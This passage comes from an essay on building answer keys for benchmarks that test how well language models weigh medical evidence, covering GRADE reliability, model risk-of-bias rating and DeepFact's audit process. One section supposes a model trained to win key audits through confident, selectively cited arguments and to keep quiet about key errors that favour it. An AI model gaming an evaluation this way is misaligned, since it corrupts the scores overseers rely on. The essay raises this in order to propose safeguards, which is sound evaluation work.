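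But counting can't be the whole explanation. When no study agrees with the review, the correct answer has no votes, so a model that always followed the majority would score zero. DeepSeek V3 scored 41%. It also got a question wrong when the vote was unanimous for the correct answer. Three trials had compared closing a hole in the heart with drug treatment for preventing strokes, and each alone led DeepSeek V3 to the review's answer, "no difference". Given all three together, it picked out a significant result in one trial's secondary analyses and answered "uncertain effect".

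Models also did poorly on questions with only one study, and none reached 60%. Since there is nothing to count in these questions, a better explanation would be that models take a study's reported result at face value, a mistake they can make with any number of studies.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured agreement. They had DeepSeek V3, one of the models tested, answer each question from each study alone, and compared its answers with the review's. "No study agrees" therefore means that DeepSeek V3 got the wrong answer from every study, and a model that misreads a study alone will probably misread it again in a group. For questions with one study, the labeling and the test are nearly the same task. This explanation is weaker for the other models, whose accuracy also rose with agreement, but it may still apply to them because models often make the same mistakes.

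The questions may also differ in difficulty. If no study alone supports the review's answer, that answer is more likely to be "uncertain effect", which models avoid anyway. The reviewers could also see more than the models, which had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, and abstracts seldom explain what went wrong in a trial.

Polzak and colleagues told the models to note each study's design, participants and level of evidence. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall performance fell by nearly 20%. The instructions contained a ranking of study designs, which doesn't help much when most of the studies are randomized trials. To test whether a model weighs studies or only counts them, a researcher could keep each study's conclusion fixed, change its size or add a serious flaw, and see whether the model's answer changes.

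### Answering from memory

Wang and Chen gave models only the question, so their test depends on what a model remembers or can work out. GPT-5 matched the verdicts from 8,533 Cochrane abstracts 67.8% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 60.3%. About 60.6% of the verdicts are "yes", so always answering "yes" would have scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini and about seven points lower than GPT-5.

The next table breaks down GPT-5's results by answer. Precision is how often GPT-5 was right when it gave that answer, recall is the share of questions with that correct answer that it got right, and F1 combines the two.

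| Stored answer | Questions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5,167 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| No | 2,309 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| No evidence | 1,054 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Wang and Chen suggest that GPT-5 reports uncertainty too rarely. But these figures imply that it answered "no evidence" about 1,300 times, more often than that answer appears in the key. It usually gave that answer to the wrong questions. Judged only by how often it expressed uncertainty, GPT-5 would have seemed slightly too cautious.

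GPT-5 matched the answer key's rating of evidence quality only 38.8% of the time. There were five options, including "missing", but we can't tell how well a model would have done by always choosing the same one, because we don't know how often each appears in the key. The question is also ambiguous, because the key has one rating per abstract, while a review often rates several outcomes separately. A model could give the correct rating for one outcome and be marked wrong because the key used the rating for another.

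GPT-4o wrote the answer key from one review abstract at a time. In a hand check of 100 items, 86 fully passed, 6 were partly correct, and the other 8 were presumably wrong. With a sample that small, the true share of items that would fully pass could be from about 78% to 91%. Even a perfect model would probably lose a noticeable share of the marks because of errors in the key.

When given the right abstract, GPT-5 scored an estimated 93.2%. This suggests that it usually interpreted the findings correctly, and some of the remaining errors are probably mistakes in the answer key. Without the abstract, it was correct 79.1% of the time for the most cited group of reviews and 59.1% for the least cited, so a test of this kind partly measures how well known the reviews are.

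Using the top three results from a search for other abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical papers, corrected 23% of GPT-5's wrong answers. Using a random abstract corrected 10%, so some of the improvement may have come simply from asking again.

On recommendations from the American Heart Association, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.0%. Its errors included 81 on recommendations based on limited data, 20 on those based on expert opinion, and only 3 on those with the best evidence. Wang and Chen don't give the number of recommendations at each level, so readers can't convert these counts into error rates. Still, the overall score alone doesn't show where the model was likely to fail.

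### Stating how strong the evidence is

In experiments run in June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open models, ranging in size from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to rate the evidence behind medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. He also trained a simple classifier to predict each grade from a model's internal activity as the model processed the claim.

The typical classifier scored 71.8 on AUROC, a measure of how well it separates the grades, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. Their median accuracy was 22.2%, against 25% for random guessing, and they had almost no correlation with the key. The models may contain information about the strength of the evidence that their stated grades don't reflect, but these results don't prove it.

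Tayebi Arasteh's own checks count against that reading. A classifier given only the words of the claims, without a language model, scored 78.9, and adding the internal activity lowered the score. Classifiers trained on two grading systems and tested on a third scored 52.0, close to chance. The signal was also strongest in the smallest model. So the classifiers seem to have relied mostly on vocabulary typical of certain sources and topics, not on any general indicator of how well a claim is supported.

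The key is also a problem. About 96% of the graded claims each report the result of one trial, so the key is mostly single-source. The grades come from an automatic score for risk of bias, with the best-scoring trials in the collection marked "moderate", the middle group "low" and the rest "very low". The models saw only a short claim, and a human expert could hardly tell from "the drug reduced pain" how the trial had ranked. The models' wrong grades are therefore a poor measure of how well they can judge evidence they can read.

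The grade "low" applies to 48.5% of the test claims, so always answering "low" would be slightly more accurate than the typical classifier, which was right 47.0% of the time. The correlations are more informative than the accuracies here, and they show that the classifiers detected something the stated grades didn't reflect.

Models seem to do better when they can read the research. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on papers about the role of microbes in cancer. All the models rated the strength of evidence much as the experts did, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more lenient and GPT-5 slightly stricter. The models listed the same methodological factors as one another far more often than the experts did. These ratings concerned individual papers, and combining many papers is harder.

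### Writing a whole conclusion

Choosing from a list is easier to mark than free text, but people usually want a written answer. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, had seven models write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which together cover 2,250 studies. Three model judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. These are the average scores for three of the models:

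| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title only | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| The title, with instructions to work in steps | 2.90 | 2.70 | 1.77 |
| Abstracts of all the right studies | 3.16 | 2.79 | 2.58 |
| Abstracts from a search, ten per query | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.31 |
| Abstracts of the right studies, with their claims reversed | 1.01 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

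The highest model score was 3.17. Providing the right abstracts raised Gemma's score a lot but added only about a quarter of a point to Gemini's when it worked in steps. Gemini could apparently recall or infer much of the conclusion from the title.

Ha and colleagues see the last row as a serious failure because no model rejected the false evidence. I don't think the test shows that the models weighed evidence badly. Every abstract had been reversed, so the studies agreed with one another, and a reviewer who saw only those abstracts might well have reported their findings. Reversing two abstracts out of eleven would be a better test, since the model could then notice a conflict.

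The way the researchers chose the meta-analyses probably made the task easier. They required each one to have an explicit main conclusion, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate whether that conclusion could be inferred from the abstracts. The rating step cut the pool from 1,463 meta-analyses to 187. It may have favored Gemini 2.5 Flash, which later got the highest score. It also tends to remove the cases where weighing evidence matters most, because their conclusions depend on flaws described only in the full papers.

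The judges' scores were close to human raters' scores on average, but they could differ by more than a point on a single conclusion. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, was much worse. Its score for Gemini's conclusions fell only from 0.855 to 0.845 when the abstracts' findings were reversed.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published results for the leading models of late 2026 on an answer key built from Cochrane reviews. The scores above for MedEvidence and Wang and Chen's test come from models of 2025 or earlier, and current models may score considerably higher. Two recent studies tested 2026 models on related tasks.

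In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell, and then showed them up to 16 results from related experiments. The models had to weigh this evidence and state the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers graded each answer against the result of a single experiment that the models hadn't seen.

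GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were fairly good at ranking likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, with AUROCs of 73.7 and 75.2. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have earned by always answering 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low. The test was designed so that half of the hypotheses were true, which isn't typical of research, so a model would lose points for starting from the reasonable assumption that most hypotheses fail. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse.

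Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved a model's probability, which is closer to a direct test of weighing evidence than anything in MedEvidence. The models usually adjusted their probabilities in the right direction but by too much, and they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way. Training an open model with a proper scoring rule lowered its Brier score to 0.177. When the researchers trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses didn't.

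The other recent study is Med Evidence Bench, in which Zhao and colleagues tested ten systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The systems scored nearly perfectly on the guideline questions, so those scores barely separated them. The open-ended tasks separated them more, but the rankings varied by task. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, came seventh on the short scenarios and first on the laboratory reports. On those reports, the systems earned on average 77% of the points for spotting the relevant information but only 37% for applying evidence to the patient. The benchmark stores the certainty of the evidence, but the main results are not broken down by it.

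### Would a single-source key have given different marks?

None of these studies marked the same answers against both a single-source key and one based on weighed evidence, so there is no direct measurement of how many marks would change or whether models would rank differently.

Three examples from MedEvidence suggest what such a comparison might find. Each question has only one study behind it, and the second column shows the answer a hurried test builder would probably have taken from that study.

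| Question | Likely single-source answer | Cochrane's answer | DeepSeek V3's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does methylphenidate reduce fatigue? | Lower | No difference | Lower |
| Does daily testing in place of isolation change the rate of COVID-19 infection? | No difference | Uncertain effect | No difference |
| Does routinely measuring the volume of stomach contents change the risk of a bowel disease in newborns? | No difference | Uncertain effect | Uncertain effect |

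In the fatigue trial, the researchers compared each group with its own starting point, and the difference disappeared when Cochrane compared the groups with each other. In the COVID-19 trial, many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 overlooked the problems in both trials, but its answers would have counted as correct under a single-source key. The newborn trial had 87 infants and two cases of the disease. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to recognize that these numbers were too small, and its answer would have counted as wrong under a single-source key for that reason.

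So the two kinds of answer key can disagree even when there is only one study, because the reviewers also judged how much that study could show. Polzak and colleagues picked these questions as illustrations, so the questions don't show how often the keys disagree.

Someone could make a proper comparison without a new benchmark by taking a sample of MedEvidence questions, having people write the answer that each study supports alone, and marking the same model replies against both those answers and the existing key. It would also help to have a few experienced reviewers answer the questions from the same abstracts and articles, because nobody knows what score a careful person would get. Polzak and colleagues contrast the models with human experts, but those experts wrote the reviews behind the key, so they match it by definition.

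## Checking the key and keeping it current

An answer key based on weighed evidence can be wrong. Two careful people may rate the same evidence differently, and new trials can make a correct verdict out of date. A builder needs some idea of how large these errors are before treating a small gap between two models' scores as meaningful.

### Do trained people agree on the rating?

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) had 25 people rate the evidence on 16 outcomes. Ten were students of research methods and 15 belonged to the group that develops GRADE. After two training exercises, each person gave a first impression and then rated the same evidence by GRADE's steps. The table shows the reliability of two raters' judgments, on a scale from 0 (the ratings are all noise) to 1 (they reflect only differences between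 the outcomes).

| How they rated | Students | GRADE members |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| GRADE | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Using GRADE more than doubled the reliability of the ratings, and even its developers agreed poorly without it. With three or four raters, reliability was higher still, at 0.74 to 0.84.

These figures fit the usual formula for averaging raters. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Solving for *r* with the two-rater figures gives about 0.49 for a single student and 0.56 for a single GRADE member. So if one trained person rates a whole key, about half of the variation in its certainty levels may be noise.

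Pairs who discussed the evidence and submitted a joint rating were no more reliable. The gain seems to come from a second independent judgment, so a builder should collect both ratings before the raters talk.

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested 13 professional reviewers, nearly half of whom had used GRADE on five reviews or fewer. Pairs of reviewers independently rated 160 summaries of evidence, with a reliability of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.68). If that figure describes a single rater, as this statistic often does, it agrees closely with the earlier result, although it looks worse.

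Agreement between raters also depends on the evidence. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity* reports that experienced reviewers can reach very different overall grades from the same material, especially when it is complex. It suggests that existing instructions may be good enough for straightforward questions with a meta-analysis. A builder with a limited budget could therefore use two raters for most questions and add a third where trials and observational studies conflict.

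If a model's answer is one level away from the key, the key may be wrong. A simple check is to score one human rater's levels against the other's, using the same formula as for the models. A model that scores about as well as that rater has probably reached the limit of what the key can measure.

### Do the levels predict anything?

Raters could agree perfectly on levels that don't reflect how reliable the findings are. One way to test the levels is to check whether findings rated "high" hold up better than the rest as new studies arrive.

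Gartlehner and colleagues took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high, each with more than eight randomized trials. For each one, they pooled only the earliest trials (the first four or six, for example) and summarized what a reviewer would have known at that point. The 13 reviewers rated the resulting 160 summaries. An early estimate counted as stable if the final estimate was similar in size and hadn't gained or lost statistical significance.

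In an earlier survey, 208 people who produce or use reviews had expected at least 86% of high-certainty estimates to stay stable. In fact, 71% to 76% did, depending on how strictly the researchers defined "similar". Respondents had expected no more than 33% of estimates at the lowest certainty level to stay stable, but 54% did by the strictest definition. Results for moderate-certainty estimates matched expectations.

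The researchers also used the C index to measure how well the ratings separated stable estimates from unstable ones. The C index is the probability that a randomly chosen stable estimate has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counted as half. It was 0.56 to 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

This is a poor result for GRADE, though I think the study is less damaging than it looks. Only 17 summaries received a high rating, so 71% means 12 of 17, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 87%. The sample also contains only questions on which the evidence eventually became strong. It leaves out topics where promising early results were followed by conflicting trials, which is where a low rating would have been a useful warning. The final estimate also includes the early trials, so some stability is automatic. The last two problems may help explain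 why Gartlehner and colleagues found that many low ratings looked too strict.

Cochrane's own updates avoid the first of these selection problems. The next table shows how often the main result kept both its direction and its statistical significance in 150 reviews that Cochrane updated with new data between 2016 and 2021.

| Certainty before the update | Reviews | Result unchanged |
|---|---|---|
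| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High certainty does seem informative here, but the three lower levels are hard to tell apart. The very low level may look better than it should, because a result that was inconclusive both before and after the update counts as unchanged. The number of problems reviewers had noted, such as risk of bias or imprecision, gave a neater order: 93% of results were unchanged with no problems, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three.

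A builder has good reason to store the reasons for each rating along with the level. It also makes sense to report how often a model separates high-certainty findings from the rest, because that distinction has the best evidence behind it. The finer distinctions between levels are weak forecasts, but they still describe what reviewers think of the studies, which is what a test of wording needs.

### Can models do the rating?

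Most research on this covers only one part of a GRADE rating, the risk of bias in a single trial. Cochrane's current tool, RoB 2, consists of factual questions in five areas, such as whether anyone could have predicted which treatment the next patient would get. The answers lead to a judgment of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 2 with Cochrane's reviewers on 100 trials. Their overall verdicts matched on 41% of the trials, with a kappa of 0.22. Claude 3 Opus did no better in a follow-up check.

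Two other studies from that year got higher figures. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials. Half of the ratings concerned the effect of being assigned a treatment and half the effect of sticking to it. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) used 75 trials, an older version of Cochrane's tool, and only the methods section of each paper. The last column below shows the score a rater would have got by giving Cochrane's most common verdict every time.

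| Test | Trials | Model matched Cochrane | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assigned treatment | 20 | 57.5% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sticking to treatment | 20 | 70% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 75 | 50.7% | 70.7% |

None of the three beats the constant answer. In the second row, Cochrane had rated all 20 trials high risk, so the model was too lenient in every disagreement. ChatGPT-4o was also too lenient. Of the 53 trials that people had rated high risk, it rated 12 low risk, and it never made the opposite mistake. When a model misses a flaw, the evidence keeps a level it should lose, so a key built from these ratings would have rewarded overclaiming.

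Cochrane's verdicts can also be disputed. The three trained reviewers who rated the same trials as Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched Cochrane on 85% of the overall verdicts about assigned treatment. They disagreed partly because some Cochrane reviewers assumed that an experienced trial team had randomized people properly even though the paper didn't say how, while the three reviewers went by what the paper said. Rose and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agreement between people ranged from 16% to 81%.

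Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human reviewers on 83.2% of the tool's factual questions, but was worse at turning the answers into a verdict. When Huang, Lai and colleagues used the tool's fixed rules for that step, agreement on the second row of the table rose from 70% to 90%. The model took about 2 minutes per trial and the people about 31, so it seems worth having a model collect the facts while people or written rules determine the verdict.

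Newer models are better at judging risk of bias. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, GPT-5 reached a weighted kappa of 0.78 with human raters on overall risk of bias, compared with 0.42 to 0.44 for two older models. But agreement was only about 0.3 on whether the way a trial measured its outcome could have biased the result.

A full GRADE rating also needs judgments about inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. One automated system matched human raters on 63.2% of the ratings for 115 Cochrane reviews (kappa 0.44). It was nearly always right about the number of participants but much less accurate on risk of bias. Comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find.

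In current practice, people remain in charge of the rating. *Induction agents for emergency tracheal intubation in critically ill adults* reviews drugs that doctors give before inserting a breathing tube. A model drafted the review's risk-of-bias verdicts and a researcher checked them, but two researchers rated the certainty of the evidence. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a guideline-writing system that automates more of the work, including the ratings, and calls in an expert when its certainty ratings diverge. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) warns that studies of such tools rarely include safeguards that readers can verify.

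### EvidenceGrade

OpenEvidence, whose medical search tool took part in Med Evidence Bench, launched a feature called EvidenceGrade in July 2026. OpenEvidence presents it as a new method that builds on GRADE and shows doctors how strong the evidence behind an answer is. The chief executive, Daniel Nadler, explained the steps in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores every paper it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance, and weighs study design, consistency, precision and directness across the papers. The result is a letter:

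- A: the best study designs achievable for the question, such as randomized trials, rigorous reviews, well-run cohort studies, or current guidelines with strong recommendations.
- B: suitable designs with notable limitations, such as small samples or surrogate outcomes.
- C: weaker designs such as expert opinion, or stronger ones with several serious limitations.
- D: case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from how the body works.
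- U: no grade possible.

These letters differ from GRADE's four levels. "Best achievable" means that a cohort study can get an A where a trial would be impossible, while GRADE would usually start the same study at low. A guideline's strong recommendation can also get an A, although strong recommendations often rest on weak evidence. A builder who entered A as "high" in a key would therefore sometimes be badly wrong.

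The launch coverage doesn't report how often the letters match expert ratings, or how often the system gives the same letter twice. The company calls the feature a starting point that doctors will help it refine. More than 690,000 US physicians use OpenEvidence, so comparing its letters with a few hundred published GRADE ratings would be valuable and shouldn't be hard. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the letters may help a builder decide which questions to look at first, but they shouldn't go into a key.

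### When similar models write the key and sit the test

Suppose a model writes the answer key by rating the evidence for 100 questions, and gets 80 right. Two other models then take the test, and each would also get 80 right against a perfect key. The first is from the same family as the model that wrote the key and makes the same 20 mistakes, so it scores 100. The second makes 20 unrelated mistakes. It agrees with the key on about 64 of the 80 correct verdicts and at most 4 of the wrong ones, so it scores between 64 and 68, more than 30 points below an equally accurate model.

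Real models don't overlap that completely, but they show signs of overlap. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify*, the models agreed with one another about randomization and departures from the planned treatment (kappas of 0.83 and 0.86) more than they agreed with people (about 0.64 to 0.71). The models might have been right and the people wrong, but a builder can't tell from the models' agreement alone.

Agreement with Cochrane can also mislead if the model has memorized the reviews. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues suspected that some of the reviews they used were in Claude's training data, so they left the tool's name out of their main prompt to make recall less likely. A model that has memorized Cochrane's verdicts will look like a good rater but may do much worse on questions nobody has reviewed, where a builder would most want its help.

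### How DeepFact corrects its key

Every key will contain some mistakes, so the builder needs a way to find and fix them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) developed one in *DeepFact* for a test of agents that check claims in long research reports written by other AI systems.

The researchers first measured how accurate a key made by experts alone would be. They had doctoral students check reports on questions from their own specialties, in fields such as public health and control theory. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and most of these were real sentences to which the researchers had added an error. In one, they changed a trait from "among the factors" behind better listening scores to the "primary factor", an overclaim like dropping a "may".

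The specialists got 87 of the 143 hidden tests right (60.8%). Since 120 of the tests contained planted errors, they must have missed at least 33 of those errors.

DeepFact's method, called audit-then-score, then works like this:

1. The key starts with the experts' verdict on each claim. From later rounds onward, it also holds a written reason.
2. A fact-checking agent, the challenger, gives its own verdict and reason for every claim.
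3. Wherever the challenger disagrees with the key, it submits its evidence as a proposed change.
4. An auditor compares the two reasons and accepts the change only if the new one is better supported.
5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the key.
6. Only then does the challenger get a score, against the new version.

The same specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, each time with a stronger challenger. Their accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4%, then about 85%, then 90.9%. The paper counts four rounds because it includes the first, in which they worked alone. The study had no group that reread the claims without an agent's help, so some of the gain may come from rereading alone. Most of the hidden tests are planted errors, so success on them doesn't show that auditors would settle a dispute about whether the zinc evidence is low or very low in certainty, which may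 have no equally clear answer.

The first audit is worth a closer look. The published percentages imply these counts for the 143 hidden tests:

| Specialist alone | Agent | Right after the audit | Wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The specialists usually took good advice and resisted bad advice. But when both sides were wrong, the audit fixed nothing. A process that starts from disagreement can't find mistakes that the key and the challenger share, so the builder should also recheck some undisputed verdicts.

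Models can disagree with an answer key even when the key is right. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) looked at stored answers that most models had contradicted in cybersecurity tests. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of them and confirmed 23.8% as errors in the key, while 65.4% were false alarms. Letting the majority of models overrule the key would have introduced far more errors than it fixed.

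### Can a persuasive model rewrite the key?

In the first audit, the specialists gave up a correct verdict in 4 of the 23 cases where the agent was wrong. Suppose a new model disputes 100 verdicts in a key of 1,000, and 40 of its objections are correct. At the rates in the table above, auditors would accept 32 of the correct objections and about 10 of the incorrect ones. The key would improve overall, but the model would gain about 10 marks for wrong answers, and any rival that answered those questions correctly would lose as many.

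Those agents were only trying to be correct, but a developer could train a model to win audits. Such a model could get more of its challenges accepted with confident explanations and well-chosen citations, particularly on questions about certainty, where it is easy to write a plausible case for either of two levels. The process also favors the challenger even if every model is honest. A challenger has no occasion to report a mistake in the key that helps it, so every accepted change raises its score.

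DeepFact has some protection against this because its maintainers monitor accuracy on the hidden tests and bring experts back once changes reach about 5% of the verdicts. Between those checks, they plan to use mostly AI auditors, which saves expert time but brings back the problem of similar models sharing mistakes. They also tried accepting a change only when a human and an AI auditor agreed. Accuracy was slightly higher with this rule than without it after the second audit (88% against 86%) but slightly lower after the third (90.2% against 90.9%), so the rule blocked some good changes along with the bad ones.

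Other protections take little work. The auditor can see the two reasons in random order, without knowing which one is already in the key or which model wrote the other. Models from several developers can submit challenges before any model is scored. For an important comparison, the builder can also publish each model's score without that model's own accepted proposals, so readers can see whether its rank depends on them.

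### A working routine

A builder could put all this together as follows.

Two people work through the GRADE steps separately, and each writes down a certainty level and the reason for every deduction. A model can fill in facts such as the number of participants, but it should not come from a developer whose models are taking the test. If that isn't possible, the builder should name the model in the results.

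When the two raters disagree, a third person decides. Both original ratings stay on file because they show how noisy the key is and which questions are borderline. If raters keep disagreeing at the same step, the instructions may be the problem. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) notes that researchers usually treat appraisal tools as fixed, and proposes using disagreements between people and models to improve the tools.

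The builder of a weighed key should hide some checks. A good hidden check is a real summary of evidence with one fact changed. For example, the builder might widen the interval for omega-3 and deaths until it includes an important benefit, then see whether the rater lowers the certainty. These items should stay out of the public key, and they need checking too. In DeepFact, the specialists reviewed the hidden answers about a month later and agreed with 99.3% of them.

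Each release of the key gets a number and a list of what changed and why, and every published score names the version so that readers can tell whether a model improved or the key changed. The builder also needs a rule for when to stop auditing, such as a fixed budget or a point at which accuracy on the hidden tests levels off. Auditing every dispute may not be necessary. When Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated auditing a random three quarters of the disputes, the key scored 89.5% on the hidden tests, only 1.4 points lower than with a full audit. With one quarter, it scored 76.2%.

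Each record should have an expiry date, by which someone must search for new studies. Based on Cochrane's updates, a high-certainty verdict might safely go three years without a new search and the others perhaps one, though these intervals are guesses and fast-moving topics need shorter ones. A retraction or a large new trial should trigger an immediate check, since even established practices can be reversed. If nobody has searched by the expiry date, the question should stop counting toward the score.

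The builder keeps every model's original replies and re-marks them when the key changes, so that all models on a leaderboard are marked against the same version. The list of changes should separate corrections from new evidence. If the old verdict was a mistake, the new marks replace the old ones. But a verdict can also change because of new evidence. One older dataset stores as true the claim that ADHD medicines don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events, which is what research from around 2011 had found. Later research with longer follow-up linked them to a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A model whose training ended before that research came out gave a reasonable answer at the time, so its reply should keep its original mark under the old version and get a second one under the new.

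## What it costs, the objections, and when it is worth doing

A builder who takes verdicts from existing reviews can work fairly quickly. Polzak and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on each MedEvidence question, so 500 questions would take about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Having a second person repeat the work independently would double that. Recording sizes, thresholds and reasons for each rating would add time, but not collecting the underlying studies for models to read would save some. Cochrane's *Data and tools* page also offers files of the estimates and risk-of-bias judgments from Cochrane reviews, which should reduce copying and copying mistakes.

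Making a new review takes far longer. Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, examined 195 publications from a public register of reviews. On average, 67.3 weeks passed between the registered start and publication, with a range of 6 to 186 weeks. This includes weeks when the reviewers were busy with other jobs or waiting for a journal. The true average may be higher, because teams entered their own start dates and could register after doing much of the early work. Teams that don't register their reviews may also work at a different pace.

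Other estimates of how long reviews take are similar or longer. Reviews of animal research took a median of 16.2 months (about 70 weeks) from start to publication, according to *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*. For Cochrane, which relies largely on volunteers, *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* cites a median of 2.4 years from protocol to published review.

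Working hours are a better guide to the cost. Borah and colleagues cite an earlier study of 37 reviews by specialists at a private company, which took a median of 1,110 hours each. MedEvidence has 284 questions drawn from 100 reviews. At that rate, a test of 500 questions would need about 176 reviews. Producing them from scratch would take about 195,000 hours, more than a thousand times as long as copying existing verdicts.

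### How far AI has cut the cost

The best-known attempt to automate reviews is otto-SR, a set of language models that screen papers, extract data and judge risk of bias. Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reported that otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that traditionally takes about 12 work-years. The saving is very large, although the 12-year estimate looks high. At 1,110 hours each, 12 reviews take about seven working years, and updating a review usually takes less work than starting one.

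In a later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the system kept 96.7% of the relevant papers during screening and extracted 93.1% of data points correctly, compared with 81.7% and 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. Two people checked its output before the final analyses, so those analyses don't show what results it would produce unsupervised. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in reviews contain errors, most of them minor.

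Huang and Lin (2026) report in *LUMEN* that their system completed five medical reviews, from the search to a draft manuscript, for $19.51 to $29.04 each in model fees and in less than 11 hours each. For all 13 outcomes that they could compare with published reviews, the system's results were in the same direction. A cheaper setup, in which one model read each paper once, reversed a finding about gallbladder surgery.

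The fees don't include the time researchers spend setting the question and checking the results. An answer key built from automated reviews could also end up too cautious, because GRADE lowers certainty ratings for unexplained inconsistency. On three of the five topics, results varied more between studies in the automated reviews than in the published ones, partly because human reviewers had used medical knowledge to regroup or recode the outcomes.

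AI models are still weak at extracting data from papers. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested five models on reviews of diseases such as Ebola and Zika. No model scored above 0.67 on extraction, where 1 means perfect agreement with experts. Epidemiologists also found that the system sometimes mistook results cited from earlier work for a paper's own findings, which could cause a pooled analysis to count one study twice. One model took 20 hours to do work that the researchers estimated would take people 385 hours. Fees ranged from $13.90 to $1,348 per disease and had little to do with quality.

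Newer work supports the same conclusion. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewPilot*, reached 0.788 on extraction using some of the same expert data, but they extracted only five fields and had used scores on this data to refine parts of their system. Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, found that open models could cut the human work of screening by about 90% without losing any relevant paper in their evaluation set. But when given the full papers, the strongest models recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that researchers had recorded and 25% of the limitations, which a rater needs to judge risk of bias.

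Even a small numerical error can change a stored verdict. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had their system review whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than other messages, mainly ones written by people. The system estimated an advantage of 0.143 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226), while an expert review had estimated 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues consider this close agreement because the gap is under 0.2. But a builder using a threshold of no effect would store "more persuasive" from the automated review and probably "little or no difference" from the expert one.

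The system found five of the experts' seven studies and added three others. One of the three came out after the experts' search, so the automated estimate may be partly an improvement. Another measured which messages people preferred, and the expert review's lead author judged it not directly relevant.

According to Cochrane, nobody has measured how often AI errors change a review's conclusions, and it is now testing this in about 15 of its own review updates. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) holds the people who make a review responsible for it, including for the decision to use AI. People who make an answer key should be responsible for it in the same way.

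At LUMEN's median price of $22.65, the model fees for 176 reviews would be about $4,000. Checking the reviews would take one person about a working year at ten hours each, though the ten hours is only a guess. That is realistic for a company or a funded research group, but probably not for someone building a test in their spare time.

### Most questions have no review

Polzak and colleagues started with 6,709 Cochrane publications from about ten years. Not all of these were usable reviews, and people ask about far more than 6,709 combinations of treatment, dose and patient. Zabaleta and Lin cite an estimate that researchers now publish 80 reviews a day, but many cover the same popular topics.

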